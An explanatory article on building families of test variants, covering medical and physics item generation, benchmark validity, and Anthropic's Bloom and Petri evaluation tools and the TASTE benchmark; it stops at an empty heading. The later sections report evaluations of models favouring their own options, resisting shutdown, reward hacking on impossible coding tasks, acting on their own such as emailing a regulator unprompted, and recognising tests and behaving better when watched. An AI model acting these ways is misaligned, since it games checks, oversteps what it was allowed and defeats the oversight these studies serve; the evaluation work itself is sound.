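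| Kind of hernia | Pain | Began | Examination | White cell count | Keyed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck, without symptoms | None | A few months ago | Protruding, painless | Normal | Ice |
| Stuck and painful | Intense | A few hours ago | Tender | Normal | Push the lump back |
| Strangulated | Severe | A few days ago | Tender and red | Raised | Surgical repair |
| Can be pushed back | Mild | A few days ago, after moving a piano | Tender, moves back | Normal | Push the lump back |

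The template has seven elements. Age has eight values, sex has two, and the location of the lump and the four signs in the table have four each. That gives 8 × 2 × 4⁵ = 16,384 combinations. Most of them describe impossible patients, such as one with a painless lump and severe pain, and the constraints leave 256.

Those 256 questions combine eight ages, two sexes, four locations and four kinds of hernia. Pain, onset, examination and blood count no longer vary separately, because each kind of hernia fixes all four. The template therefore has one substantive axis, with four values, and three surface axes. Each kind of hernia appears in 64 questions, and a candidate who memorised the four rows of the table could answer all 256.

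Test developers sometimes call such near-copies "clones" or "Franken-items", according to Gierl and Lai. To reduce the similarity, Lai let whole sentences vary as well as the words inside them, which raised the count to 12,287. The wording became more varied, but the questions still concerned the same four kinds of hernia, and new faults appeared. One of the four sample questions printed in the thesis contains the sentence "There is tender and reducible in the umbilicus". Two of the samples describe the same kind of hernia, with mild pain and a lump that moves back, yet the keyed answer is to push it back in one and surgical repair in the other. This may be only a slip in preparing the page, but the author would still have to read the variants together with their keys to find it.

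Lai neither had experts rate the hernia questions nor tested them on candidates. The best-known ratings come from another experiment, *Evaluating the quality of medical multiple-choice items created with automated processes* (2013). Specialists wrote 15 questions about treatment by hand and made 15 more from item models, and a second group wrote another 15 by hand. Four medical experts then rated all 45 without knowing how each was made. The generated questions were comparable to the handwritten ones on seven of eight measures of quality, but fewer of their wrong options were plausible. When the experts guessed how each question was made, they were right 42% of the time, whereas answering "by hand" every time would have scored 67%. A question that looks good may still be easier or harder than its parent, however, and experts are poor judges of whether it is.

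### When harmless changes alter the difficulty

Westacott, Badger and colleagues (2023) reported the most detailed test of this in medicine in *Automated Item Generation*. They took 50 existing questions from the bank that British medical schools share and changed only elements they expected to be incidental. Software listed 15 variants of each parent. Two of the researchers picked the four that differed most and put one in each of four exam papers. 2,218 final-year students at 12 medical schools each sat one of the papers.

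The researchers had to drop four parent questions. Two had two correct answers each, and a third was unclear and too advanced. The fourth became faulty when its variants were generated, because some changes to its details made more than one option correct. This fault did not show up in the students' results, and the researchers found it only when they read the variants side by side.

For 21 of the remaining 46 parents, the share of students who answered correctly differed by at least 15 percentage points between the easiest variant and the hardest. The researchers could suggest a cause for 14 of these, usually that one variant departed from the textbook description of the disease. In a question on kidney stones, 60% of students answered one version correctly and 30% another, apparently because only one version described the pain as running from "loin to groin", the phrase that students learn.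 In a question about chronic lung disease, more students ordered a scan for cancer when the patient had "lost 2 kg in weight" than when the patient's weight was steady. The researchers considered the loss too small to matter, and the right answer was the same in both versions.

Expert panels had estimated how likely a barely competent student was to answer each variant correctly. For the kidney-stone question, their estimates ranged only from 52% to 60%. Westacott and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors recognise a disease however the question describes it, and so fail to notice how much students depend on the familiar phrase. If so, an expert who approves a variant as "the same question" may misjudge how difficult it is for students.

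The figure of 21 out of 46 probably overstates the problem. Each school sat only one paper, so differences in scores between variants could partly reflect differences between schools. Average scores ranged from 55% on one paper to 65% on another. If the schools' students accounted for all of that gap, even perfectly matched variants would typically differ by ten points, not far below the threshold of 15. The researchers had also deliberately chosen the most dissimilar variants. A 30-point gap is harder to attribute to the students, but the proposed causes remain guesses because several details changed at once. In a question about an inflamed gallbladder, for example, the variants with a typical location of pain also had lower levels of an enzyme that would suggest a different disease.

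Results in mathematics and science are more reassuring. In *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty*, Chen, Zilles and colleagues (2019) analysed two years of student answers to over 300 question generators in four university courses. In most cases the choice of values had no significant effect on difficulty. This could be partly because there were too few answers per version to detect an effect, but it is also to be expected when mostly numbers vary. Changing a friction coefficient rarely suggests a different method, but a 2-kilogram weight loss in a medical question can suggest a different disease. Fuzzy tasks are more like the medical questions because their details also give clues about what matters.

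Drift also harms some uses of a test more than others. Bejar and colleagues simulated an exam that treated all questions from an item model as equally hard when they weren't. Candidates' scores became less precise but not biased, because a candidate who got some unusually hard variants also got some unusually easy ones. In their trial with real candidates, scores on the generated test agreed with ordinary GRE scores about as well as two sittings of the GRE agree with each other. An evaluator who compares variants along one axis can't rely on this averaging, because if every variant with an email thread is harder than its twin with a table, the errors are all in the same direction.

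AI evaluators can at least avoid the problem with the schools by giving every variant to the same model many times, in sessions where it has no memory of earlier attempts. Any consistent gap in results between two variants then comes from the variants, though if they differ in several details, it may still be unclear which details caused it.

### Variants written by language models

Language models have recently taken over part of the writing. In *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026) wanted banks of interchangeable mechanics problems large enough to publish before the exam, so that memorising the answers would be harder than learning the physics. An instructor picks a template problem and divides its features into "contextual" ones, such as who is pulling what, and "structural" ones, such as the numbers and the direction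 of the force. Following a chain of prompts, the model then invents the contexts, writes and runs code that picks values within set limits, and assembles and checks the problems. This is close to the full method, with a trusted example, named axes and a model as writer, except that the answers are numbers a program can verify.

In one of their banks, someone pulls or pushes an object across a rough surface at constant speed. The force makes an angle of between 10° and 60° with the ground. For an upward pull, the horizontal part of the force balances friction:

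F cos θ = μ(mg − F sin θ),

where F is the force, θ its angle, μ the coefficient of friction, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a downward push the minus sign becomes a plus, because the push presses the object into the ground. Solving for the force then gives F = μmg / (cos θ − μ sin θ). With μ = 0.73, a value that appears in one of their examples, and a push at 60°, the denominator is negative, which means that no push at that angle could keep the object moving. Each value is within its permitted range, but the combination is impossible. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the force to be positive. They also have the model choose the context before the numbers, so that a couch doesn't end up with the mass of a backpack.

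Students might be asked for the mass, the force or the coefficient of friction. These questions are probably not equally hard. The mass and the coefficient each appear once in the equation, but the force appears on both sides, so a student has to collect the terms before solving. An element the instructor treats as safe to vary may therefore be a radical.

Liu and colleagues used 20 banks in three midterm exams for a class of more than 220 students and found no statistically significant differences in difficulty in 75% of the banks. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because each student saw only one problem from a bank. If 220 students shared ten problems, each problem would have about 22 answers, and a 60% success rate would have a 95% margin of error of about 20 points. A bank could therefore pass this test despite gaps as large as many of those in the medical study.

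They also had 17 small and medium-sized open language models attempt problems from 20 banks, as an inexpensive way to check the problems before students see them. The models' results indicated that 70% of the banks were uniform in difficulty, and they matched the students' results moderately well for some banks. In two banks that had proved uneven in difficulty, the models' wrong answers pointed to ambiguous wording, conditions that the text only implied, and arrangements that invite common mistakes in physics.

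Having models attempt a question seems safer than asking them how hard it is. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgements of difficulty with data from a large reading and writing test. All the models had trouble identifying hard questions, and GPT-5.4, the most advanced of them, tended to rate questions as easier than they were. Wang and colleagues warn that more capable models may rate most questions as easy. So an instruction to write ten variants "of equal difficulty" relies on a judgement that models make badly.

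### How much 100 variants are worth

Suppose an evaluator writes 10 equally difficult variants of each of 10 parent questions. A model that can answer one question about a strangulated hernia can probably answer another, so the second result adds little information.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. Let m be the number of variants per parent, σ² the variance of a single result, and ρ the correlation between two results from the same parent. If the results were independent, their total for one parent would have variance mσ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, making the variance mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The design effect is the factor in square brackets. Dividing the number of questions by it gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

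With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 100 variants carry the information of about 18 independent questions. If the pass rate is 60%, the 95% margin is about 22 points either way, compared with 10 for independent questions. More variants of the same parents hardly help, while more parents help a great deal:

| Parents | Variants of each | Total questions | Equivalent independent questions, if ρ = 0.5 |
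|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 33 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and an evaluator has to estimate the actual value from results. At 0.1, the 10 parents with 10 variants each would give about as much information as 53 independent questions. If a model either passes every variant of a parent or fails them all, the correlation is 1 and they give only as much as 10. Exam-makers can accept near-copies because each candidate sees one question from each family and the rest are there for security. An evaluator who gives all of them to one model collects the same information repeatedly.

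The first row of the table counts against an evaluation with a single canonical task only if the evaluator wants to make claims about a wider field, such as surgery or business analysis. The calculation treats the parents as a sample from that field. If the claim concerns only the 72 memo tasks that the director's axes allow, a random sample of those tasks represents them, and no penalty for having one parent applies. The result could be a precise estimate of how well a model advises on trials of this kind, but very little evidence of how well it does an analyst's job.

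### Defining and sampling what a benchmark measures

Construct validity is psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of it in 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts coded the papers. Some of the coding involved judgement, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 papers that two people reviewed (a chance-corrected score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect). The sample ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

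Most of the papers, 78.2%, defined what they set out to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". For such concepts, Bean and colleagues recommend also stating what the concept excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. A canonical task with named axes can help define the concept by showing which tasks are included, but it doesn't explain why those tasks represent the concept. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure.

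The review found that 55.2% of the benchmarks at least partly used what it calls targeted sampling, in which authors define a task space and deliberately choose tasks from it. The recipe assistant's grid of 16 queries would count as this. Only 17.1% drew any of their tasks at random from a defined space, which an evaluator needs to do to generalise from a sample to the whole space. Another 12.3% relied entirely on easily available datasets. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because it doesn't allow calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger ones. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, without which a reader cannot tell whether a difference between two models is real or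 due to chance in which questions were included.

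## Bloom: behaviour tests generated from a description and example transcripts

Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, uses language models both to write test templates and to fill them in, whereas in automatic item generation people write the templates. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as flattering users or resisting shutdown, and can add example transcripts of a model behaving that way. Bloom then generates scenarios, runs them with the model under test (the target) and scores the results. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used the tool to test 16 models for four behaviours and produced the tests in only a few days.

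Bloom uses only part of the full method. Models write the tasks, and a language model grades them mainly from the description of the behaviour. An example transcript is less than a canonical task because it has no grader of its own and is optional. The original version has a setting for how varied the scenarios should be but no named axes, which a later version added.

### Self-preferential bias from seed to score

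Everything the researcher supplies goes into a configuration file called the seed. It holds the description, any examples, the choice of models and settings such as the length of the conversations. One of the four behaviours was self-preferential bias, which the description defines as a model knowingly choosing options that favour itself when it is meant to judge neutrally. Bloom turns this into scores in four stages:

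1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and examples, and writes a fuller account of how the behaviour appears and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account, which keeps them on the subject and makes them less likely to refuse.
2. **Ideation.** A model writes the scenarios, including the situation, the user and the target's system prompt (its standing instructions). In one scenario, the target might have to pick the best of several abstracts for a research paper. They are about equally good, but one supposedly comes from the target itself.
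3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and simulates any tools that the target calls, improvising as it goes. For self-preferential bias, one question and one answer are enough.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present, and can also score qualities such as realism. A second model, the meta-judge, then reports on the whole suite.

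The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Unlike with a pass rate, a lower elicitation rate is better.

Gupta and colleagues count any choice of the target's own option as bias, whatever reason the target gives. This is easy to judge, but it drops the word "knowingly" from the definition and counts some innocent choices. A target that chose at random among three equally good abstracts would pick its own a third of the time. In the chart published with Anthropic's announcement, the rate is 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 53% and 61% for most GPT models. Without knowing how many options each question had, a reader can't tell how much of this is bias.

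An earlier test in Anthropic's system card (its published safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoids the problem by measuring how a model's choices change when an option is tied to the model's identity. A named axis could do the same in Bloom by varying which abstract carries the target's name while keeping the abstracts themselves fixed.

Comparisons between models are less affected, because every model's results include some innocent choices. Gupta and colleagues supplied four examples in the system card's format and generated three suites of 50 tests for each of four Claude models. Bloom ranked the models in the same order as the system card, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. The match is unlikely to be luck, since four models can be ranked in 24 ways, but the examples made Bloom's test close to a repeat of the original. Gupta and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 had a lower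 bias score when it reasoned for longer, because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it spread its choices more evenly.

### A diversity setting or named variations

Bloom's diversity setting is the fraction of tests that are distinct base scenarios. At 0.2, a suite of 50 tests has 0.2 × 50 = 10 base scenarios. The ideation model then writes four slightly changed versions of each, for a total of 10 + 40 = 50 tests. Because of the design effect, those 50 tests may provide little more information than 10 unrelated ones.

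The diversity setting works as intended, at least as judged by a model. Gupta and colleagues generated six suites at different settings, and the meta-judge rated how diverse they were without access to the settings. Its ratings followed the settings closely.

A low setting lets the researcher see whether small changes affect the score. Among the ten groups of five variants, scores varied most in groups whose average was near the middle of the scale. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such scenarios are unstable and can produce either high or low scores. Part of this pattern comes from the limits of the scale, because scores from 1 to 10 with average m can have a standard deviation of at most √((m − 1)(10 − m)), which is 4.5 at the midpoint but only about 2.1 when the average is 9.5. Running unaltered scenarios five times each produced the same pattern, so it doesn't show that the perturbations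 themselves had any effect.

With the diversity setting, the model also chooses what to change, though the author can make that choice in the later version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*. This version combines Bloom with Petri, another Anthropic tool, in which an "auditor" model follows instructions for each scenario to probe a target more broadly. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation.

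Petri Bloom calls its axes "variations" and has two ready-made ones. "Noise" is a surface axis that changes an unimportant detail, such as the user's name. "Emotional pressure" adds urgency or strong feeling to the request, and is usually a substantive axis because it makes good behaviour harder. The author can define others in a sentence or two. The documentation's example is a user who poses as an authority figure and gives orders as though nobody should question them.

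Each variation makes one minimal change to each base scenario. Five scenarios with two variations therefore give 5 × (1 + 2) = 15 tests. No test combines two variations, so a target that gives in only to someone who is both emotional and a manager would pass the whole suite.

Naming the axis makes the results easier to interpret. If scores rise under emotional pressure, the author knows to suspect the pressure, whereas with unnamed perturbations the author has to read the scenarios and guess why the scores differ. But with only five scenarios, all five scores would move in the same direction one time in 16 even if pressure had no effect. The auditor also improvises, so the two conversations in a pair will differ in other ways. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom can't guarantee a change of exactly one word. Asking for diversity in general is still the better way to find situations that the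 author hasn't thought of.

The grader may also need to change with the axis. Petri Bloom has a model write a scoring rubric for the behaviour, but it writes the rubric and the variations in parallel, so the rubric can't reflect what the variations changed. Suppose that in one variation an executive orders the target to pick an abstract immediately and not to lecture anyone about conflicts of interest. Declining, which was a good answer in the base scenario, would now be disobedience, and a target that picks its own abstract may only be following orders. The documentation's judging instruction for this behaviour would still count that choice as bias. Petri Bloom saves the scenarios and rubrics as readable files, so an author can catch such cases before running the test.

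*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows how useful a single controlled axis can be. It tested whether models trained on certain stories give harmful advice after a user is rude. Bloom wrote 12 scenarios from a description alone, covering six domains, including insulin doses, mortgages and circuit breakers. Each scenario ran 60 times per model with a rude message and 60 times without one, which gives 720 conversations per model in each condition. The auditor wasn't told which behaviour was under test, so it couldn't steer the conversation towards harmful advice. However, a generator can drift from even a one-sentence specification. The description asked for safety-critical situations, but one of the 12 scenarios is about reviving a sourdough starter and another is about making a database query faster.

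### Deliberate quirks and human scores

Nobody knows how often an ordinary model shows a given behaviour, so Bloom's rates can't be checked directly. Gupta and colleagues instead used system prompts to give models one of ten quirks, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects or becoming ever more cheerful as a conversation goes on. They hid these prompts from the models that ran and judged the conversations. For each quirk, they generated suites of 50 conversations with the quirky model and with its ordinary counterpart, and repeated this three times.

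Bloom clearly separated the two models for nine of the ten quirks. On Anthropic's chart, for example, the elicitation rate for defending objects is near zero for the ordinary model and about 70% for the quirky one. However, the system prompt that told the target to perform each quirk used the same description that Bloom received in its seed. The result shows that the pipeline works when the gap between models is large and the description is exact. It is weaker evidence that Bloom can tell apart two ordinary models, where the gap is smaller and the description may not fit so well.

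The tenth quirk was self-promotion. With examples in the seed, the ordinary model scored about 65% and the quirky one about 57%. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model did promote itself about as often as the quirky one, so there was no gap to detect. The scenarios may be partly why. Petri Bloom's documentation describes the quirk as a subtle bias when summarising or presenting information, and its prompt limits the bias to borderline cases. But according to the meta-judge's report, the quirky model promoted itself when users directly asked it to compare itself with human alternatives. Most models would probably say something in their own favour when asked that. Plain summarising tasks might have shown a difference.

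Gupta and colleagues checked the judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and comparing their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order). Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, GPT-5 0.47 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B 0.23. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The comparison also favoured the Claude models, because the team had refined the judge's prompts by studying those models' mistakes.

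A high correlation doesn't guarantee a correct elicitation rate. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would rank them correctly but push many over the threshold of 7. So Gupta and colleagues also sorted the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus's scores agreed best with the human scores at the two ends, where agreement matters most for a threshold.

An independent project got similar results with a different judge. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) used Bloom's first two stages to help build a benchmark of 904 scenarios, and people reviewed every machine-written one. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with human raters on 50 transcripts, 30 of them chosen because they were borderline. But each scenario also listed specific good and bad behaviours, and the judge and raters agreed very poorly on which bad ones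 had occurred (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect). A judge's total score may therefore be usable even if its explanation of what went wrong is unreliable.

### What the example transcripts add

In the quirk experiment, Gupta and colleagues ran every suite with and without example transcripts, and the examples did not noticeably widen the gap between quirky and ordinary models. This is less surprising given that the description already contained the exact instructions behind the quirk, which left little for the examples to add.

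Example transcripts mattered more for self-preferential bias, where a single example raised the elicitation rate and further examples of the same kind added little. Without any, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a different sort of test. One test asked the target to rank three anonymous abstracts, one of which described a training method similar to Claude's. Another offered three versions of a search program, one written in Claude's typical style. Gupta and colleagues consider these tests valid too, but the tests measure something else. A model that prefers an abstract with its own name on it is favouring itself, whereas one that prefers code in its own style may like the style without recognising the code as its own. The written definition allowed both formats, and one example was enough to show which was meant.

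Petri Bloom's documentation recommends two to five examples that show different sides of the behaviour and says they significantly improve the scenarios, though it reports no measurements. This claim is compatible with the quirk result, because scenarios can become more realistic or varied without separating two models any better.

An experiment with Petri suggests that a few sentences of explanation can provide much of the benefit of an example. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested four pairings of auditor and target for reward hacking (here, using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks). When the auditor could read transcripts of the target attempting a related benchmark, average scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. But the auditor had also received the benchmark's abstract, and most of the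 increase remained when it received only the abstract. The effect was absent when Slater and colleagues framed the same behaviour differently, and they found no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests. The transcripts showed the auditor how the target behaves, not what a generator should write, but the result is still a reason to test the accompanying text alone before crediting examples with an improvement.

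### Skew from examples and from the choice of model

Examples can also change a suite in ways the author didn't intend. Gupta and colleagues had Bloom write 100 questions to test for political bias, then added two politically charged example prompts, one from each side of American politics. The new questions were noticeably more charged in both directions, though their topics and types did not move towards those of the examples. Bloom's standard prompt already includes an instruction not to "fixate too heavily on any seed examples", which evidently wasn't enough to stop the generator from copying their tone.

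The generating model also skewed the questions. Every model covered the topics fairly evenly, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the others, Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant, and GPT-5's were almost all neutral. When Opus could search the web and was told to look at the two parties' websites, it mostly asked neutral policy questions instead. A target that stays balanced on a neutral policy question may not stay balanced with an angry user, so two suites built from the same description could give the same target quite different scores.

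None of these set-ups produced many questions about culture, one of the three categories that Gupta and colleagues used to classify the results. More diversity in general might not have helped, since every generator had the same gap. An axis for type of question, with culture as one of its values, would have fixed this. Axes for political slant and strength of feeling would let the author choose a balance that otherwise depends on the generator.

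The model that plays the user can affect the results even when the scenarios are fixed. For three of the quirks, Gupta and colleagues kept the same 50 scenarios and the same judge, and changed only the model playing the user. One of these quirks was growing ever more cheerful. With most models playing the user, the average scores of the quirky and ordinary models differed by about 6 points, but with GPT-5 they differed by only 1 point. Someone who had used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the quirk barely existed. In Gupta and colleagues' experience, GPT-5 is better at simulating complex technical environments and Opus 4.1 is better at drawing out behaviour in conversation, so the best model to use may depend on the behaviour being tested.

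### Why a score needs its seed

Because of these experiments, Gupta and colleagues say that anyone who cites a Bloom score should also cite its seed. "Model X shows self-preferential bias in 40% of cases" is incomplete without it, because the percentage depends on the examples, the length of the conversation, and the models that wrote, ran and judged the tests. A difference between two published rates could come entirely from differences in these.

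Comparing models within one seed is safer, but the ranking can still change with Bloom's settings. Gupta and colleagues reran the test for self-preferential bias under different settings and measured how well the rankings of the four Claude models agreed, using Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they varied how hard Bloom's own models reasoned. The average correlation between pairs of k rankings is (kW − 1)/(k − 1), which for the four levels of reasoning gives (4 × 0.38 − 1)/3, or about 0.17. Random rankings would often agree that well. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model under nearly every setting, but the order of the other three depended heavily on the settings.

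*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found relative scores from Petri dependable in an easier case, where one of the scores almost perfectly separated models with their safety training intact from versions without it. That difference, like the quirks, is large and much easier to detect than the differences among four Claude models.

Bloom writes new scenarios each time it runs, so the same seed doesn't guarantee the same tests. Gupta and colleagues found that elicitation rates usually varied little between runs, though they varied more for self-preservation. For an exact comparison, researchers also have to keep the scenarios. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) used Petri Bloom to generate one suite on self-preservation and reused it for every model. It requested 40 scenarios but got only 36 valid ones, a shortfall that the seed alone would not have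 shown. Because the auditor's behaviour can still vary when the scenarios are fixed, it also ran the suite three times on one model to estimate the remaining noise.

### Scenarios that look like tests

A generated scenario can contain signs that it is artificial, such as a company with no history or a secret left in plain view. If the target recognises a test, it may behave better than it would in real use. In Gupta and colleagues' four main suites, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly remarked that they seemed to be in an evaluation. Opus 4.5 also had some of the lowest elicitation rates, and it is unclear from the scores how much of that was due to suspicion of a test rather than good behaviour. When Sonnet 4.5 was tested for self-preferential bias, discarding conversations that scored high for unrealism, invalidity or awareness of the test slightly raised the elicitation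 rate.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) distinguishes two kinds of clue that a scenario is a test. Some come from the environment, such as an implausible user or tools that return inconsistent results, and an author can usually remove them. Others come from the task. A test of whether a model abuses its authority has to give it unusual authority, so an author can't remove that clue without losing the test. Anthropic made two changes to reduce clues from the environment. A classifier checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. The team also rewrote Petri's scenario instructions by hand, adding concrete background, making opportunities to misbehave subtler, and placing them later.

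On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced spoken awareness of the test by a median of 37.2%, the rewritten instructions by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with both changes, a model that had mentioned the test in 20% of conversations would still mention it in about 10.5%. The figures don't cover unspoken awareness, which Anthropic expects also fell, though it had no concrete evidence of how much. Petri Bloom has an optional realism filter, which is off by default.

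As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some had missed the opportunity, which now came later and among mundane material. Realism therefore behaved like a substantive axis, since a lower score on the new version could mean either that the model saw the opportunity and held back or that it never noticed it.

Since a model's output may not show that it suspects a test, *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) instead gives a judge model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and has it pick out the test. The realism win rate is how often the judge picks wrongly, so a test it couldn't distinguish from real use would score about 50%. On coding tests of reward hacking, Petri's ordinary transcripts scored 4.6%. The score rose to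 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often in both cases.

That last result may not hold for other models. Slater and colleagues gave Petri's auditor real code too, and reward-hacking scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of auditor and target and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Scores in the other two pairings were already close to the minimum, so they could hardly fall.

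Better materials help less when the situation is suspicious. In a scenario where the target learns that it is about to be shut down and could prevent it, Kissane and colleagues found a win rate near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%. The same judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* similarly found that, in tests of sycophancy, more realistic individual messages did not make whole conversations more convincing, because the scenarios were still harmful and the exchanges still had an unnatural structure.

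The most recent attempt, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), uses a copy of the target as a critic. The auditor drafts its next move, the copy suggests how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. The copy then picks the more convincing version. With four drafts per move and two rounds of revision, the win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. In tests of coding agents, running the target inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%. Even with these changes, the target can still easily spot most of the tests.

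The conversations became more realistic partly by following their original instructions less closely. This drop was steepest with GPT-5.5, whose critiques took the purpose of the test into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Scenarios that still followed their instructions also became more realistic. The revised conversations were less blunt and more gradual, which raised scores for concerning behaviour for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowered them for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, while GPT-5.5 no longer faced the dramatic situations that had prompted it to do things like email a regulator without being asked.

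Human readers are less critical than these judges. In Petrova and Burden's benchmark, people gave 100 scenarios an average "realism" score of 4.10 out of 5. That score includes ratings for clarity, relevance and fit with the intended behaviour, which were all higher than the two ratings closest to realism, naturalness (3.91) and plausibility (3.86). The benchmark mixes Bloom's scenarios with handwritten ones and ones found with Petri, so the ratings don't show how realistic Bloom's own scenarios are.

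## TASTE: making a trusted grader for research judgement

Choosing between research projects is a fuzzy task because researchers want different things from a project and it can take years to learn whether they chose well. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark, built at Anthropic, for one part of this skill. A model reads two AI safety research proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. Its score is the share of pairs it gets right.

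Most of the effort in TASTE went into the grader. TASTE starts from human-written seeds and uses model-written proposals, but it has no canonical task or named axes. Its grader is a set of 92 recorded preferences rather than a procedure that someone could apply to a new variant, so experts must rate every new pair.

### From 93 human proposals to 135 new ones

The seeds are 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, UK AISI and the non-profit Redwood Research pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and wrote a question that might have prompted it. In one, a researcher complains that defences against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads) do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks, and asks what research would help. Baig and colleagues added more questions and discarded any that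 were vague or gave away the original idea, which left 45.

Opus then wrote 80 proposals for each question. Most of its prompts included summaries of research papers, which varied between runs to make the proposals differ. Several rounds of grading and selection, mostly by models, cut the 80 proposals to three per question, 135 in all.

Because nobody named what should vary, it is hard to tell from TASTE whether models are worse at judging some kinds of proposal than others, such as ambitious projects compared with cheap ones. The selection may also have narrowed the range of proposals, because it favoured new ones that a model rated as closely resembling a human-written one. Baig and colleagues thought this improved quality but reduced novelty. It also made ideas unlike any of the human-written proposals less likely to reach the raters.

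### Individual ratings, discussion and revised ratings

Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and gave their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Under the rubric, they were to overlook easily fixed details, such as the choice of dataset, and to judge the idea itself, not how well it answered the question.

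The four researchers then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores. For every five questions, they spent 90 minutes rating and 60 minutes discussing, or about ten minutes per proposal.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers from different pairs. This matters because two people who have just talked may agree only because one gave way. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites studies of grant panels in which discussion reduced disagreement among members without making the final score more reliable.

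For two proposals written for the same question, researchers in different pairs agreed this often:

| Confidence of the researcher | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that agreement improved from 53% to 68%, but this reflects both discussion and a filter for strongly confident judgements. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which stayed near the 50% expected by chance. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement rose by nine points, but with only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 16 points.

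The evidence that discussion helps is stronger for proposals that answer different questions. When the researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart, agreement was 59% before discussion and 79% after. Even this figure depends heavily on a few proposals that appear in many pairs. Baig and colleagues also tried averaging the two partners' original scores, but this did not improve agreement. Discussion may therefore help more by showing people which of their views deserve confidence than by bringing them to the same view.

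The recordings suggest why it can't do more. A model sorted 129 disagreements by main cause. In 37% of them, a researcher had misread the proposal, found the text confusing, not known about earlier work, or interpreted the question differently. A conversation can usually clear these up. In another 44%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, or gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. The remaining 19% had other causes.

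### What each filter removes

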